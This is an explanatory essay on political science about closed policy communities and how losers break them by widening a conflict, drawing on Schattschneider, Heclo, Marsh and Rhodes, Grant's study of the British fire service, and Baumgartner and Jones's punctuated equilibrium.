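# Expanding the scope of conflict to break closed policy communities

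## What a closed policy community is

Expanding the scope of conflict is a political strategy in which the losing side of a dispute draws in people who had taken no part in it, hoping that a larger audience will change the result. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the idea its classic form. He used "scope" to mean how many people, and which people, take part in a conflict. The usual target is a policy field that a small circle runs with little outside attention. Pesticide rules, trucking rates, trunk roads and fire cover have each had long periods when a few officials, specialists and organised interests decided nearly everything among themselves.

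Political scientists call the people and organisations regularly active in one policy field a policy subsystem. A closed policy community is a small, stable subsystem whose members share a view of the issue and keep others out. The concept developed separately in the United States and Britain, and some of the confusion about it arises because scholars in the two countries use the same words for different things.

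### The iron triangle

The best-known American model of a closed subsystem is the iron triangle, which consists of an executive agency, the congressional committee that oversees it, and the interest group with the most at stake, often a regulated industry. In the encyclopedia entry *Iron Triangles*, Mitnick explains what holds the three together.

A member of Congress wants to be re-elected. An industry that matters to the member's district can help with campaign money and its employees' votes, so the member seeks a seat on the committee that handles the industry's affairs, promotes friendly bills and stops hostile ones. The agency that regulates the industry depends on Congress for its budget. Since an agency's performance is hard to measure, legislators judge it largely by what they hear, much of which is complaints from the industry. An agency that keeps the industry content protects its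 budget and spares its officials a humiliating public hearing. In return, the industry gets favourable rules and often protection from competitors.

Agencies' reliance on firms for information strengthens the arrangement. American administrative law requires agencies to build a record of evidence for their decisions, and the easiest source is usually the firms themselves, which present the evidence in a way that supports their own case. Regulators' later careers also strengthen the arrangement. In 1970 Robert Fellmeth and associates examined the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal body that then regulated railways, trucking and barges. Of the last eleven commissioners to leave, nine had gone to work in the industry or as lawyers representing it, and two had retired.

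Mitnick thinks this model, in which everyone follows self-interest, is too simple. Joseph Eastman, long the ICC's chairman in the 1920s and 1930s, was dedicated to serving the public. He would have been insulted by economists' later conclusion that his work shielded railways, trucks and barges from competing with one another. The triangle also proved less rigid than its name suggests. From the late 1960s, appeals courts, which had mostly asked whether an agency followed its procedures, began to ask whether the evidence supported its decision. Citizen groups, many of them founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, gave Congress and the agencies a second source of information. The president also sometimes stepped in after a scandal. With the courts, citizen groups and the president involved, the triangle becomes what Mitnick calls a "jelly hexagon", in which the industry can no longer count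 on winning. Some triangles survived these changes, and Mitnick gives navel oranges as an example.

### Heclo's objection

The political scientist Hugh Heclo (1978) made a more general criticism in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, where he called the iron triangle "disastrously incomplete", though not wrong. He argued that scholars had based it mainly on early studies of agriculture, water and public works, and that people who looked for triangles in newer fields such as energy or consumer protection missed how many people were involved.

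Heclo called these groups issue networks, which are large, loose subsystems that are easy to enter and whose members often disagree. Members share knowledge of a policy problem, and joining requires the effort of keeping up with it. One member might be a regular at local planning hearings, another a professor the White House calls for a quick opinion. Members come and go, conviction often matters more to them than money, and nobody appears to be in charge.

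His main example was President Carter's energy plan. Experts close to the conservation movement drafted it and largely bypassed the government's economists, who then forced last-minute amendments. Once the plan reached Congress, tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups interested in jobs joined in, and nobody could form a coalition from so many knowledgeable people.

Heclo cautioned that it would be "foolish" to suggest that issue networks were about to replace the small closed groups. The networks overlaid the older arrangements and gradually worked their way into them. Social Security, which a few insiders had quietly managed for a generation, became controversial, and environmental politics reached the Army Corps of Engineers, until then the textbook case of closed control. *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Cairney 2011), adds that a closed policy community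 can exist inside an issue network, and that the wider debate may hide where decisions are made. The number of voices in a debate is therefore a poor test of openness, since a field can have hundreds of commentators while only a dozen people make the decisions.

Heclo also did not assume that a more open system was more democratic. Only a small minority of citizens belong to any issue network. Its specialists earn their reputations by finding complications and challenging accepted wisdom, so they have little reason to end an argument. Ordinary people who hear experts keep contradicting each other may stop believing any of them. Heclo thought policy activists were likely to replace the insiders, and that the general public might feel no better represented.

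### The European scale

In 1979, Jeremy Richardson and Grant Jordan used "policy community" to describe the close working relations between civil servants and interest groups in Britain. They believed these relations explained policy better than party manifestos or parliamentary debates did. Jordan and Cairney (2013) recall in *What is the ‘Dominant Model’ of British Policy Making?* that the term was loose at first. Later writers, especially critics, made it more exclusive than its inventors intended, which also made it easier to refute.

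David Marsh and R. A. W. Rhodes produced the stricter version in 1992. They put the policy community at one end of a scale and the issue network at the other. Dowding (1995), in *Model or Metaphor?*, reproduces their list of contrasts, which in condensed form runs:

| | Policy community | Issue network |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Very few; members deliberately keep some groups out | Many |
| Interests | Mainly economic or professional | The full range of affected interests |
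| Contact | Frequent, on everything related to the issue | Varies in frequency and intensity |
| Continuity | Members, values and results persist | Access comes and goes |
| Agreement | Shared basic values; members accept the results | Some agreement, constant conflict |
| Resources | Every member has something to trade | Some have little to trade; government mostly consults them |
| Discipline | Leaders can deliver their members | Leaders' control varies |
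| Power | Roughly balanced; all members gain by staying | Unequal; one side's gain is another's loss |

Most fields lie somewhere between the two columns, and few may fit the left-hand one. Grant (2005), in *Bringing Policy Communities Back In*, cites research on British government departments that found very few networks tight enough to count as policy communities. The one clear case was the relationship between the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the chief police officers.

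Cairney notes that in the United States "policy community" may mean something much more open, closer to a coalition of advocates. John Kingdon, the best-known American user of the term, studied how issues reach the government's agenda. He used it for the specialists in a field, whether or not they agree about anything. Herweg, in *Clarifying the Concept of Policy Communities in the Multiple Streams Approach*, finds that Kingdon describes policy communities more than he defines them, and that scholars haven't agreed on a better definition. Adding the word "closed" removes the ambiguity.

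Dowding's deeper objection is that calling British farm policy a closed community only redescribes it. He argues that the explanation has to come from the bargaining power of the people involved. Farmers had struck agreements with the government in wartime, when the country needed food from marginal land, and European farm policy later entrenched their position. The label doesn't explain why a community formed or what would break it. This seems right, and it means that a test for closure can show that a field is closed, but explaining why requires studying the field's history.

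### Why governments hand decisions to specialists

Closed communities often begin for respectable reasons. Government is too big for its leaders to follow everything, and as Cairney puts it, decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore 99 others. Jordan and Cairney describe how ministers leave those other issues to their officials, who rely on organisations that know the subject. The organisations trade their knowledge for influence over the decision. They can also bring their members' consent and help carry out the policy, which matters to civil servants because they are unelected and badly placed to impose anything. These reasons apply whichever party is in office, so most of the relationships survive a change of government.

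Expertise is the usual justification for leaving policy to specialists. *Delegation to Nonexperts*, a law review article, observes that people want clean drinking water and safe medicines without expecting legislators to spend years studying water chemistry and pharmacology. *Delegating for Trust*, another, finds this explanation incomplete because it leaves unexplained why Congress does not build more capacity of its own. It argues that another reason to delegate is that administrative procedure makes an agency's decisions credibly rational and transparent. This argument depends on outsiders being able to inspect the agency's reasoning, so it does not support a policy community closed to their scrutiny.

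Experts also use their expertise to exclude outsiders. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose theory of sudden policy change explains how closed arrangements collapse, observed that experts in every field spend much of their time persuading others that outsiders are unqualified. According to Texas Politics, a University of Texas teaching site, closed subgovernments may be efficient and give expertise proper weight, but they may also lead to backroom deals and escape public accountability. The site proposes broadening the scope of conflict as a remedy.

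### A checklist for closure

Six questions drawn from these accounts apply to any field, from fire engines to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their development).

1. **Participants.** How many people and organisations regularly take part, and are they the same ones year after year?
2. **Barriers to entry.** What does a newcomer need: an invitation, technical training, money, a seat on a committee?
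3. **Policy image.** Do the participants share one understanding of what the issue is about, and of whether it is a good thing or a bad one?
4. **Control of the venue.** A venue is a body able to make binding decisions, such as an agency, a legislature or a court. Do the insiders control the one that decides?
5. **Visibility.** Do journalists, voters and senior politicians notice the decisions?
6. **Losers.** When participants lose, do they accept the result or take the dispute outside?

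In *Government, Interest Groups and Policy Change*, Richardson (2000) writes that a member who loses can either accept defeat and hope to win next time or look for another venue. Cairney explains that insiders tend to stay quiet because they know a public quarrel would bring in new people and dilute their influence. Silence in a closed policy community may therefore mean that members are content or that they are protecting their influence, and only their private papers are likely to show which.

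Grant used papers in the National Archives to trace a policy community around the British fire service that stayed closed for more than 60 years. A 1938 law made fire protection a duty of local authorities, and the Home Office set up an advisory committee of local authority associations and professional fire bodies. Officials chose the members carefully. In the 1920s they had turned away Lloyd's, the insurance market, from a royal commission on fires. They kept the firefighters' union out of the new arrangements until a wartime minister, Herbert Morrison, overruled them. Morrison then told the union to watch its language if it wanted the department's confidence.

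The members all saw the fire service as a technical service that put out fires in buildings. Around the Second World War a civil servant, Sir Arthur Dixon, devised standards that ranked areas mainly by their property. In the version that lasted to the end of the century, a call from a city centre brought three engines, the first two within five minutes. Suburban housing, where most fire deaths occurred, got one engine in eight to ten minutes. Reviews in 1974 and 1985 kept the same categories. Hardly anyone outside the community noticed, since more than 90 per cent of the public said in surveys that they were satisfied, though they knew very little about how good the service was. Even the national strike of 1977–78, which was about pay, left the standards unchanged. In 1995–97 fire killed 1.24 people per 100,000 in Britain, compared with 1.01 in France, 0.98 in Germany and 1.86 in the United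 States.

Outside pressure ended this arrangement. Another pay dispute, in 2002–03, led to strikes and an independent review backed at the top of government, and ministers abolished the old standards.

Grant identifies four conditions from the case that favour closure: little public interest, a technical subject, a satisfied public, and no dispute between political parties over whether the state or private firms should provide the service. This partly answers Dowding's objection, because the conditions indicate where to expect closed communities. But the fire service met all four, so the case cannot show which of them contributed to closure.

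### Closure and capture

Closure concerns who takes part in decisions. Critics of a closed field often say that the industry has captured its regulator, which is a different claim, about whom the decisions serve and who brought that about. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler, quotes the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who define capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

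The fire service meets every test for closure but fits the definition of capture badly. Its standards favoured commercial property over lives, but Grant traces them to a civil servant's scheme and to a committee that wanted agreement among technicians. No regulated industry controlled the Home Office. A closed community may also serve the public well. Mitnick points out that career regulators in technical fields are often highly professional and see themselves as problem-solvers. The definition of capture also doesn't require secrecy or a small membership, so an industry could in principle shape the rules of an open field in its favour.

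Capture is also harder to prove than closure. A membership list and a set of minutes provide much of the evidence needed to show closure. To prove capture, an investigator must first define the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, admits that this is difficult and suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed as the standard. The investigator must then show that the industry moved policy away from that interest. Even then, capture may be a matter of degree, since Moss and Carpenter conclude that it is not absolute.

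Many people who allege capture skip these steps. Carpenter and Moss (2014) give an early American example in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to advise a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), because the older such a commission got, the more it would see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways had captured the ICC, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only a prediction by one man with an interest in the matter.

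## Schattschneider's theory of how the audience decides a conflict

Schattschneider's theory explains why taking a dispute outside a closed policy community can help the loser, and why winners try to prevent it. He gave an early version in September 1957, as president of the American Political Science Association, and the full version in his book *The Semisovereign People* (1960). The book partly attacked the group theory of politics then current in political science, which held that policy follows from the balance of pressure among organised interests. He thought this balance was a poor guide to policy because it changes as soon as somebody else joins the conflict.

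### Why the crowd matters

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, illustrates the idea with a quarrel between Tom and Dick. If Harry intervenes, the quarrel changes no matter what he does, and each later arrival changes it again. In the book, Schattschneider uses a riot instead. Disch (2018), in *Realism for Democrats*, points out that Schattschneider meant the riot to show how contagious conflict is, not to warn readers about mobs.

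Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a page from an archive of graduate students' notes, quotes the steps of the argument from the book. A fight attracts spectators, who can overwhelm the few people at the centre and so decide the result if they take sides. They do, because an audience is "never really neutral", and they are very unlikely to reinforce both camps equally. A forecast based on the strength of the original contestants will therefore probably be wrong.

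A small majority among bystanders can outweigh a large advantage among the original participants. Suppose nine insiders face three challengers, 100 bystanders join, and everyone counts equally. If the bystanders split evenly, the insiders keep their lead of six. If 54 of them back the challengers, the challengers win by 57 to 55.

Schattschneider's argument needs the composition of the crowd as well as its size. He wrote that the outcome of every conflict depends on the *extent* to which the audience becomes involved. That can't be literally true, since with the same numbers, a crowd of any size that splits evenly leaves the insiders six ahead. His argument works better as a claim about who joins.

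Schattschneider calculated that moving a dispute from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million multiplies its scope by 3,500. That figure is an upper limit, because most of the state will never hear of the dispute, and a bigger potential audience helps the challengers only if some of it notices and cares. In the 1957 address, he named scope as one of four things that could change the result of a conflict, along with intensity (how strongly people feel involved), visibility (how well they can see what is going on) and direction (the line along which they divide).

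### Keeping a fight private and making it public

Schattschneider called the tendency to keep a conflict among its original contestants privatization, and the opposing tendency to draw in outsiders socialization. While a conflict stays private, the contestants usually know one another's strength and can tell who will win. The weaker side therefore has little to lose by bringing in outsiders, even if it can't be sure what they will do. The stronger side already has the result it wants, which outsiders can only put at risk.

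Schattschneider applied this theory to business in a passage reproduced on Quotewise, a quotation site. He argued that firms that lose to other firms ask the government for help, while the dominant firms resist any appeal to it. On this view, a lobbying campaign is often a sign that someone has already lost a private conflict.

The surest way to narrow a conflict is to keep it out of the public domain, so that no authority can intervene. Schattschneider thought several popular ideas served this purpose, among them individualism, free private enterprise, localism, privacy and economy in government. Each gives people a respectable reason to say that a dispute is nobody else's business. He saw attacks on the size of government the same way, since a government with fewer powers can do less for a loser who appeals to it. Public bodies can also keep conflicts narrow by meeting in private. Wikisum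 quotes his example of a school board whose president said that discussions would stay closed and the board would announce only its decisions. Fear also keeps conflicts from spreading, because people who expect severe punishment for starting a fight don't start one, and others can mistake their silence for agreement.

People who want to widen a conflict appeal to ideas such as equality, justice, equal protection of the laws, and freedom of speech and association. These ideas are universal, so invoking them turns a particular grievance into a matter for everyone. Schattschneider thought the civil rights of minorities were best understood as a means of making conflict visible. Collective bargaining had turned wages, once a matter between an employer and a worker, into a contest between large organisations. The migration of Black Americans out of the South had made race relations a national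 question.

Schattschneider also thought delay and complicated procedure helped to widen conflicts. He defended the separation of powers and two-chamber legislatures, which many people regarded as undemocratic, by arguing that they postpone decisions and so give the losing side time and occasions to agitate.

### The mobilization of bias

No set of institutions gives every conflict an equal chance. Schattschneider used the term "mobilization of bias" for the way institutions and customs organise some disputes into politics and keep others out. He compared institutions to the rules of football, which allow some kinds of violence and penalise others. He observed that Americans hold a great many elections, yet cannot vote on millions of issues, or cannot vote on them when they want to. People in large metropolitan areas had plenty of grievances about urban life but no institutions that could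 act on them. The bias may be open, as under apartheid, or may lie in procedures that look neutral. Disch's examples of such procedures are voter identification rules and obscure provisions of the tax code.

Schattschneider's main American target was the pressure system, his term for the organised groups that lobby government. According to Wikisum's summary, he found that business groups dominated and that people of higher social and economic standing were more likely to join associations of any kind. Most of the population had nobody lobbying for it. These findings challenged the pluralists, who held that power in the United States was spread among many competing groups and tended to assume that people with a common interest would organise to defend it. In the book's best-known line, the "heavenly chorus" of pluralism "sings with a strong upper-class accent".

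Lobbying widens a private conflict, but only a little. Adamany (1972), in *The Political Science of E. E. Schattschneider*, notes Schattschneider's view that a pressure group is a minority trying to control policy without becoming a majority. A party has to win elections, so it must seek support far beyond any one group. Schattschneider thought competition between parties gave ordinary people their best chance of influence. This competition also gave party leaders some independence from their backers. Business had to support the Republicans because it had no alternative, and organised labour was usually in the same position with the Democrats.

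When Schattschneider was writing, about 40 per cent of American adults did not vote. He took this as evidence that the choices on offer ignored what non-voters needed, though many of his contemporaries put it down to apathy. He thought that if non-voters became an organised force, they might produce "the most painless revolution in history". Disch offers a later case in support. More than four million people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 did not vote in 2016, and only 43 per cent of them said that a candidate had contacted them. This fits Schattschneider's interpretation but doesn't establish it, because campaigns may not contact people they already consider unlikely to vote.

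#### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took the idea further in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), a response to Robert Dahl. Dahl had studied important decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, to find out whether one elite regularly got its way. He found different groups winning on different issues and concluded that the city had no ruling elite. Bachrach and Baratz objected that he had examined only issues that had reached the point of decision. They argued that power has a second face, which people exercise by confining decision-making to safe issues, and called this nondecision-making. A group can do it by influencing a community's values, myths or political procedures so that a threatening demand never gets a hearing. The online textbook from SLCC Pressbooks notes that Dahl's method has the advantage of studying outcomes anyone can observe, but for the same reason directs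 attention to the obvious.

The British fire service shows both the appeal of the idea and the difficulty with it. A researcher who studied only the advisory committee's decisions would have found technicians agreeing with one another and missed the suburban households that the standards served badly. It is harder to tell how those households' case stayed off the agenda. The officials' attempt to exclude the firefighters' union looks like deliberate control, but the committee members' shared view of their job could have kept the question from arising without anyone suppressing it.

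The word "nondecision" covers both explanations, but they need different evidence. To show deliberate control, an investigator has to find somebody who blocked a demand. A general bias leaves fewer traces, such as grievances that people voice elsewhere but never in the official forum. Researchers argued for years about how to study nondecisions, and in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) were still defending their position against Geoffrey Debnam's criticism. By then, Steven Lukes had proposed a third face of power, in which the powerful shape what other people want, so that no grievance forms. This is even harder to test, because the investigator has to say what people would have wanted otherwise.

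### The displacement of conflicts

A crowd that joins a conflict may also change what the conflict is about. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, the fourth chapter of his book, Schattschneider (1960) draws the political world as a circle and divides it with two different lines. People on the same side of one line can be on opposite sides of the other. Each possible line divides the same people over a different question and produces a different majority.

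A country can't be deeply divided along two lines at once. To win a serious conflict, each side has to hold together people who disagree about other things, which it does by playing down those disagreements. A politician who wants to start a new conflict must therefore weaken the old one, which changes who is allied with whom. The American sociologist E. A. Ross had argued that many criss-crossing divisions make a society calmer because each one tempers the rest. Schattschneider replied that this would follow only if the divisions were equally strong. Since people care far more about some conflicts than others, the stronger conflicts displace the weaker ones.

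Schattschneider concluded that the greatest danger to any faction is a "flank attack" from a bigger and quite possibly irrelevant quarrel that draws away its supporters' attention. His chief example is the Populist movement of the 1890s, which united western and southern farmers until a revival of the old antagonism between the regions split it. Groups on opposite sides of that antagonism gained from the split. Southern conservatives kept control of their region, and the right wing of the Republican Party became supreme in the North and West.

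A shared interest also does not determine which side people take. Schattschneider quotes an account of the 1856 election in which the anti-immigrant Know-Nothings detested both Irish and German immigrants, yet all the Irish became Democrats and almost all the Germans became Republicans.

#### An example with 100 voters

Suppose 60 of 100 voters favour a reform and 40 oppose it, and the two parties, A and B, are the same size.

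| | Party A | Party B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Favour the reform | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Oppose the reform | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If everyone votes on the merits, the reform wins by 60 to 40. Now party A adopts it, party B comes out against it, and everyone votes with their party. The reform gains the 15 opponents in A and loses the 25 supporters in B:

60 + 15 − 25 = 50.

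A comfortable majority has become a tie because 40 people are now voting against their own opinion of the reform. Nobody has changed their mind about it, and the electorate has the same members as before.

A party fight helps a cause only if the opponents it wins over in the adopting party outnumber the supporters it loses in the other. If only half of each cross-pressured group follows its party, support falls to 55. If party B's supporters defect while party A's opponents stay opposed, it falls to 35. If party A's opponents switch while party B's supporters stay, it rises to 75. The same calculation applies to any campaign with supporters in both parties, including one for AI safety.

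The original advocates lose influence over the reform as well as votes. Before the party fight, all 60 supporters wanted the reform. Afterwards, 25 of them vote against it, and the 50 who vote for it include 15 who dislike it but are loyal to party A. Party A's leaders have no votes to spare, so those 15 are in a strong position to ask for a weaker version. The 35 real supporters can't credibly threaten to leave, because party B now opposes the reform. Schattschneider thought organised labour was stuck with the Democrats in much the same way. Party A's leaders may also care more about beating party B than about the reform, and they can drop it or trade it away if that helps.

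This is the practical meaning of Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". He connected the point to scope in another line, which appears in SMU's *Schattschneider Reading Questions*, saying that whoever decides what the game is about also decides who can get into it. Newcomers can cause trouble for the people who invited them even if they are not hostile. The rapid growth of the Democratic Party after 1932, for example, set off a conflict between its old local organisations and its new members.

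The example also shows why the reform's 40 opponents might welcome a party fight. They would lose if voters divided over the reform itself, but they can get a tie without bringing in any new voters if the division is by party instead. Displacement is thus a second strategy for losers that can defeat a cause most people support.

Schattschneider thought politicians constantly tried this strategy and nearly always failed. A new conflict has to be intense and visible enough to displace the old ones. It is more likely to succeed if it runs parallel to other divisions, so that their partisans can join it, and if many people are already tired of the existing line-up. The current majority has good reason to keep fighting its existing opponents. Sometimes both parties avoid an issue because it would split each of them internally. In the table, party B divides evenly over the reform, so its leaders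 might well prefer never to mention it.

### Objections and replies

The rich and powerful also widen conflicts. Disch points to the Koch brothers, American billionaires who funded supposedly grass-roots opposition to President Obama's health insurance law and to climate legislation. She adds that political parties, which Schattschneider trusted to open conflicts up, can also narrow them. Schattschneider's own 1957 address includes a similar case: interests opposed to public housing were pressing for local referendums on housing projects. A referendum widens the conflict by bringing thousands of voters into a decision that officials would otherwise make, but it also confines the conflict to one town.

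The usual reply is that weakness here means weakness in a particular dispute at a particular moment. A billionaire who is about to lose a vote in Congress is a loser in this sense, and so is a property owner whose city council favours public housing. This seems a fair reading of Schattschneider, who was already writing about losers *within* business, but it removes some of the theory's democratic appeal. If anybody who is losing has a motive to go public, the rich will often be better at it, and a noisy public campaign doesn't show that the weak are running it. A winning side may also go public if it is confident of the crowd and wants a more decisive win, so the claim that losers widen conflicts is best taken as a tendency.

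The crowd may also dislike the challengers and side with the insiders. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that the crowd will favor one side. Many challengers who go public will still lose, but the gamble makes sense for those who would otherwise be certain to lose.

Schattschneider's theory has more difficulty with conflicts that draw no crowd. His example of a riot suggests that crowds gather by themselves, yet he also wrote that the public can do no more on its own initiative than a locomotive can do without rails, so somebody has to organise it. Disch traces a later debate on this point. David Truman had argued that groups form when something threatens their interests. Mancur Olson replied that most individuals would lose more by joining than they would gain. Jack Walker then asked why the number of American interest groups had nevertheless risen so much since the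 Second World War, and attributed the increase to patrons, such as government agencies, foundations, corporations, unions and wealthy individuals, who fund them. Walker's answer helps explain how an audience forms, but if an audience needs a patron, then patrons have a large say in which conflicts get one, and the upper-class bias of lobbying may extend to the audience as well.

People can't join a conflict they haven't heard of. The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* credits him with the concept of agenda-setting, but counts his lack of attention to the media among his book's shortcomings. Later users of the theory have had to fill this gap. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who start from the premise that business normally wins regulatory disputes and argue that a well-publicised scandal can bring in the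 missing audience. But their cases include scandals that led to no reform, and Culpepper expects businesses to gradually undo many of the gains once attention moves on.

A more basic complaint is that the theory may be true by definition. If an observer labels whichever side went public "the loser", no case can contradict the claim that losers go public. Similarly, someone who sees the challengers win can always say that the scope must have been wide enough. Schattschneider did little to prevent this. He opened the 1957 address by saying that a point of view "is not something that can be proved". His way of writing also favored memorable sentences that left out exceptions. Adamany reports that he judged his prose by how forceful and persuasive it sounded aloud, and revised it after reading it to his wife, Florence.

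### What would count against the theory

A researcher can escape the circle by recording which side is ahead before anyone goes public. The evidence could be the policy in force, the likely votes in the committee or agency that will decide, or what the contestants themselves expect. The theory then has consequences that might turn out false. Any of these findings, over a good number of disputes, would count against it:

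- The side that is ahead goes public as often as the side that is behind, and insiders make no particular effort to keep disputes quiet.
- The original balance of strength forecasts the result just as well in disputes that widen as in similar disputes that stay private.
- Bystanders who join divide in roughly the same proportions as the original contestants.
- After the parties take opposite positions on an issue, voters go on dividing over it exactly as they did before.

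The last of these would be evidence against displacement but not against the rest of the theory. A single failed campaign would not be evidence against any of it, because Schattschneider expected most attempts to fail.

The second test matters most to anyone planning a campaign, but it is hard to run fairly. People choose which disputes to publicise, and presumably pick those in which they expect the public to agree with them. Challengers would then win a larger share of widened disputes than of private ones even if publicity had no effect. Disputes that became public by accident, through a leak or a disaster that neither side arranged, allow a fairer test. They are still imperfect, since a disaster usually produces evidence against the insiders as well as attracting an audience.

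## Baumgartner and Jones's theory of sudden policy change

Schattschneider explained why losers try to draw in a wider audience, but he said less about what happens inside government when they succeed. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed that question in a 1991 article and a 1993 book. They traced American policy on pesticides, smoking, nuclear power and several other subjects over decades, and found that policies tended to stay almost unchanged for years and then change a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in 1972 that species mostly stay the same and change in bursts.

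Political scientists already had separate theories of policy stability and policy change, but Baumgartner and Jones wanted one theory that explained both. They argued that the arrangements that keep a policy stable for years also make the eventual change large.

### What holds a policy monopoly together

A policy monopoly combines an institution that limits who can take part in policymaking with a powerful idea that justifies the arrangement. In the second edition of *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Jones and Baumgartner (2010) complain that earlier scholars described the institutions but neglected the ideas. The most useful ideas for justifying a monopoly are ones like progress, fairness and economic growth, which nobody in serious politics can oppose.

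Outsiders know an issue through its policy image, which is the common understanding of it. While the image is favourable, people outside the field either support the policy or don't care about it, so they stay away and insiders can keep describing the issue as they like. The image and the institution reinforce each other, so a policy monopoly can last for decades, but damage to either can destroy both.

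Any issue can have many images. Smoking, for example, can be seen as a matter of health, jobs, tax revenue or civil liberties. *Punctuated Equilibrium* notes that a focus on health leads governments to restrict tobacco, while a focus on the economy leads them to support the industry.

The dominant image can also change completely. In 1957 officials at the US Department of Agriculture convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government began spraying almost all of the South. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recount in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that two decades later the public connected pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. New evidence of harm had appeared, so rhetoric alone did not change the image. Pesticides still killed insects and protected crops, but people no longer thought mainly about those benefits.

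### How a monopoly breaks

The break usually begins when critics who are losing inside the closed community publicise a side of the issue that the insiders have left out. The critics are trying to interest other people with the power to decide, so they don't have to convert the insiders. A new image of the issue gives those other people a claim to be involved. For example, agriculture officials are the obvious people to run pesticide policy when pesticides are seen as a way to grow more food, but a health committee can reasonably ask for a say once pesticides are seen as a cause of cancer.

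Once people in a second venue take up the issue, they hold hearings, publish findings or make rulings of their own. News coverage of these spreads the unfavourable image to more people, some of whom run other venues. As more critical bodies join, the image gets worse, and more politicians see an advantage in joining. Eventually the original insiders can no longer settle the matter among themselves. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, called this "subsystem collapse", meaning that people who do not generally support the industry can now intrude in important ways. They recognised that there are degrees of collapse.

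American environmental policy followed these steps in the late 1960s. Environmental groups that kept losing regulatory decisions in one part of the federal government appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which gave the groups more access to the courts and prepared the way for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

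This spiral is positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one more likely. A closed policy community normally operates through negative feedback, in which a disturbance sets off a reaction that cancels it. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones compare this to a thermostat. For example, a firm complains, the agency adjusts a rule, the complaint stops, and policy ends up close to where it began.

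Positive feedback can start without anybody changing their mind about the policy. Legislators, officials and lobbyists prefer to spend their time on issues where change seems possible, so they watch what others are doing. Suppose a legislator values a part in a successful reform at 10 and the effort of campaigning for it at 2. If she gives the reform a 10 per cent chance, her expected benefit is 1 and she works on something else. If several colleagues take it up and she raises her estimate to 30 per cent, her expected benefit is 3 and she joins, which improves the reform's chances and gives the next person more reason to join.

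People can also weigh only a few aspects of a complicated issue at once. A legislator who cares about both farm incomes and public health may support pesticides when she is thinking about farms and oppose them when she is thinking about health, even though her values haven't changed.

The spiral often fails to start. Insiders defend the old image, usually with more money and better connections than their critics. Jones and Baumgartner think these advantages shrink in public, since technical expertise and inside contacts may not help much against an emotional media campaign. But challengers can also do worse in a public fight than they did in the private one. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) cites Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration policy in Europe, where immigrant rights groups won cases in national courts and their opponents then went to the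 European Union and weakened those victories. Both sides were venue shopping, which means taking a dispute to the body they thought most likely to decide in their favour.

### Why most issues wait

The theory rests on the fact that every government can pay attention to only so many issues at once. The American social scientist Herbert Simon pointed out that a person can give conscious attention to only about one thing at a time. Governments partly escape this limit by dividing work among policy subsystems, so that specialists in farming, aviation and pensions can all work at the same time. Simon called this parallel processing. Congress as a whole and the president still have to take up major issues one or a few at a time, which is serial processing.

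Parallel processing works only because leaders ignore most of what the specialists are doing. If they supervised every field, they would again have to handle issues one by one. Suppose a government has 1,000 issues and its leaders can give serious attention to ten a year. Each issue would get their attention once a century on average. Most would wait even longer, because a few issues, such as the state of the economy, take up a place every year. The inattention that protects insiders would therefore exist even if insiders did nothing to encourage it.

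### Friction and the threshold

Jones and Baumgartner's later work puts more weight on resistance to change. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) calls this resistance "friction" rather than "gridlock", which implies that nothing can move. Friction holds a policy in place until the pressure for change is strong enough. *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones) divides friction into two kinds. Cognitive friction occurs when powerful people are unwilling to see that change is needed, because of ideology or loyalty to a group that benefits. Institutional friction comes from rules, such as the requirement that both houses of Congress pass a bill.

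Suppose, for example, that pressure for change grows by 1 unit a year, but policy moves only when 5 units have built up. Policy then moves by the full 5 units, and the pressure drops to zero.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pressure before any change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Change in policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Over the first five years policy moves by 5 units, the same total as if officials had adjusted it by 1 unit every year, so friction changes only the timing. Pressure rose by the same amount in year 5 as in every other year, so that year's reform had no special cause. If the threshold is doubled to 10, policy stays still for nine years and then jumps by 10, which shows that stronger resistance makes reforms rarer and larger.

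Jones and Baumgartner express their theory in equations. In a system without friction, the response R to a signal of strength S would be R = βS, where β is the benefit of acting on the signal. With a fixed cost C, this becomes R = βS − C, so weak signals get no response and the response to strong ones is reduced by C. They think the costs of political action are not fixed and probably fall as the signal gets stronger, because people who might have blocked a change can join the bandwagon instead. Governments then do too little about weak signals and may do too much about strong ones.

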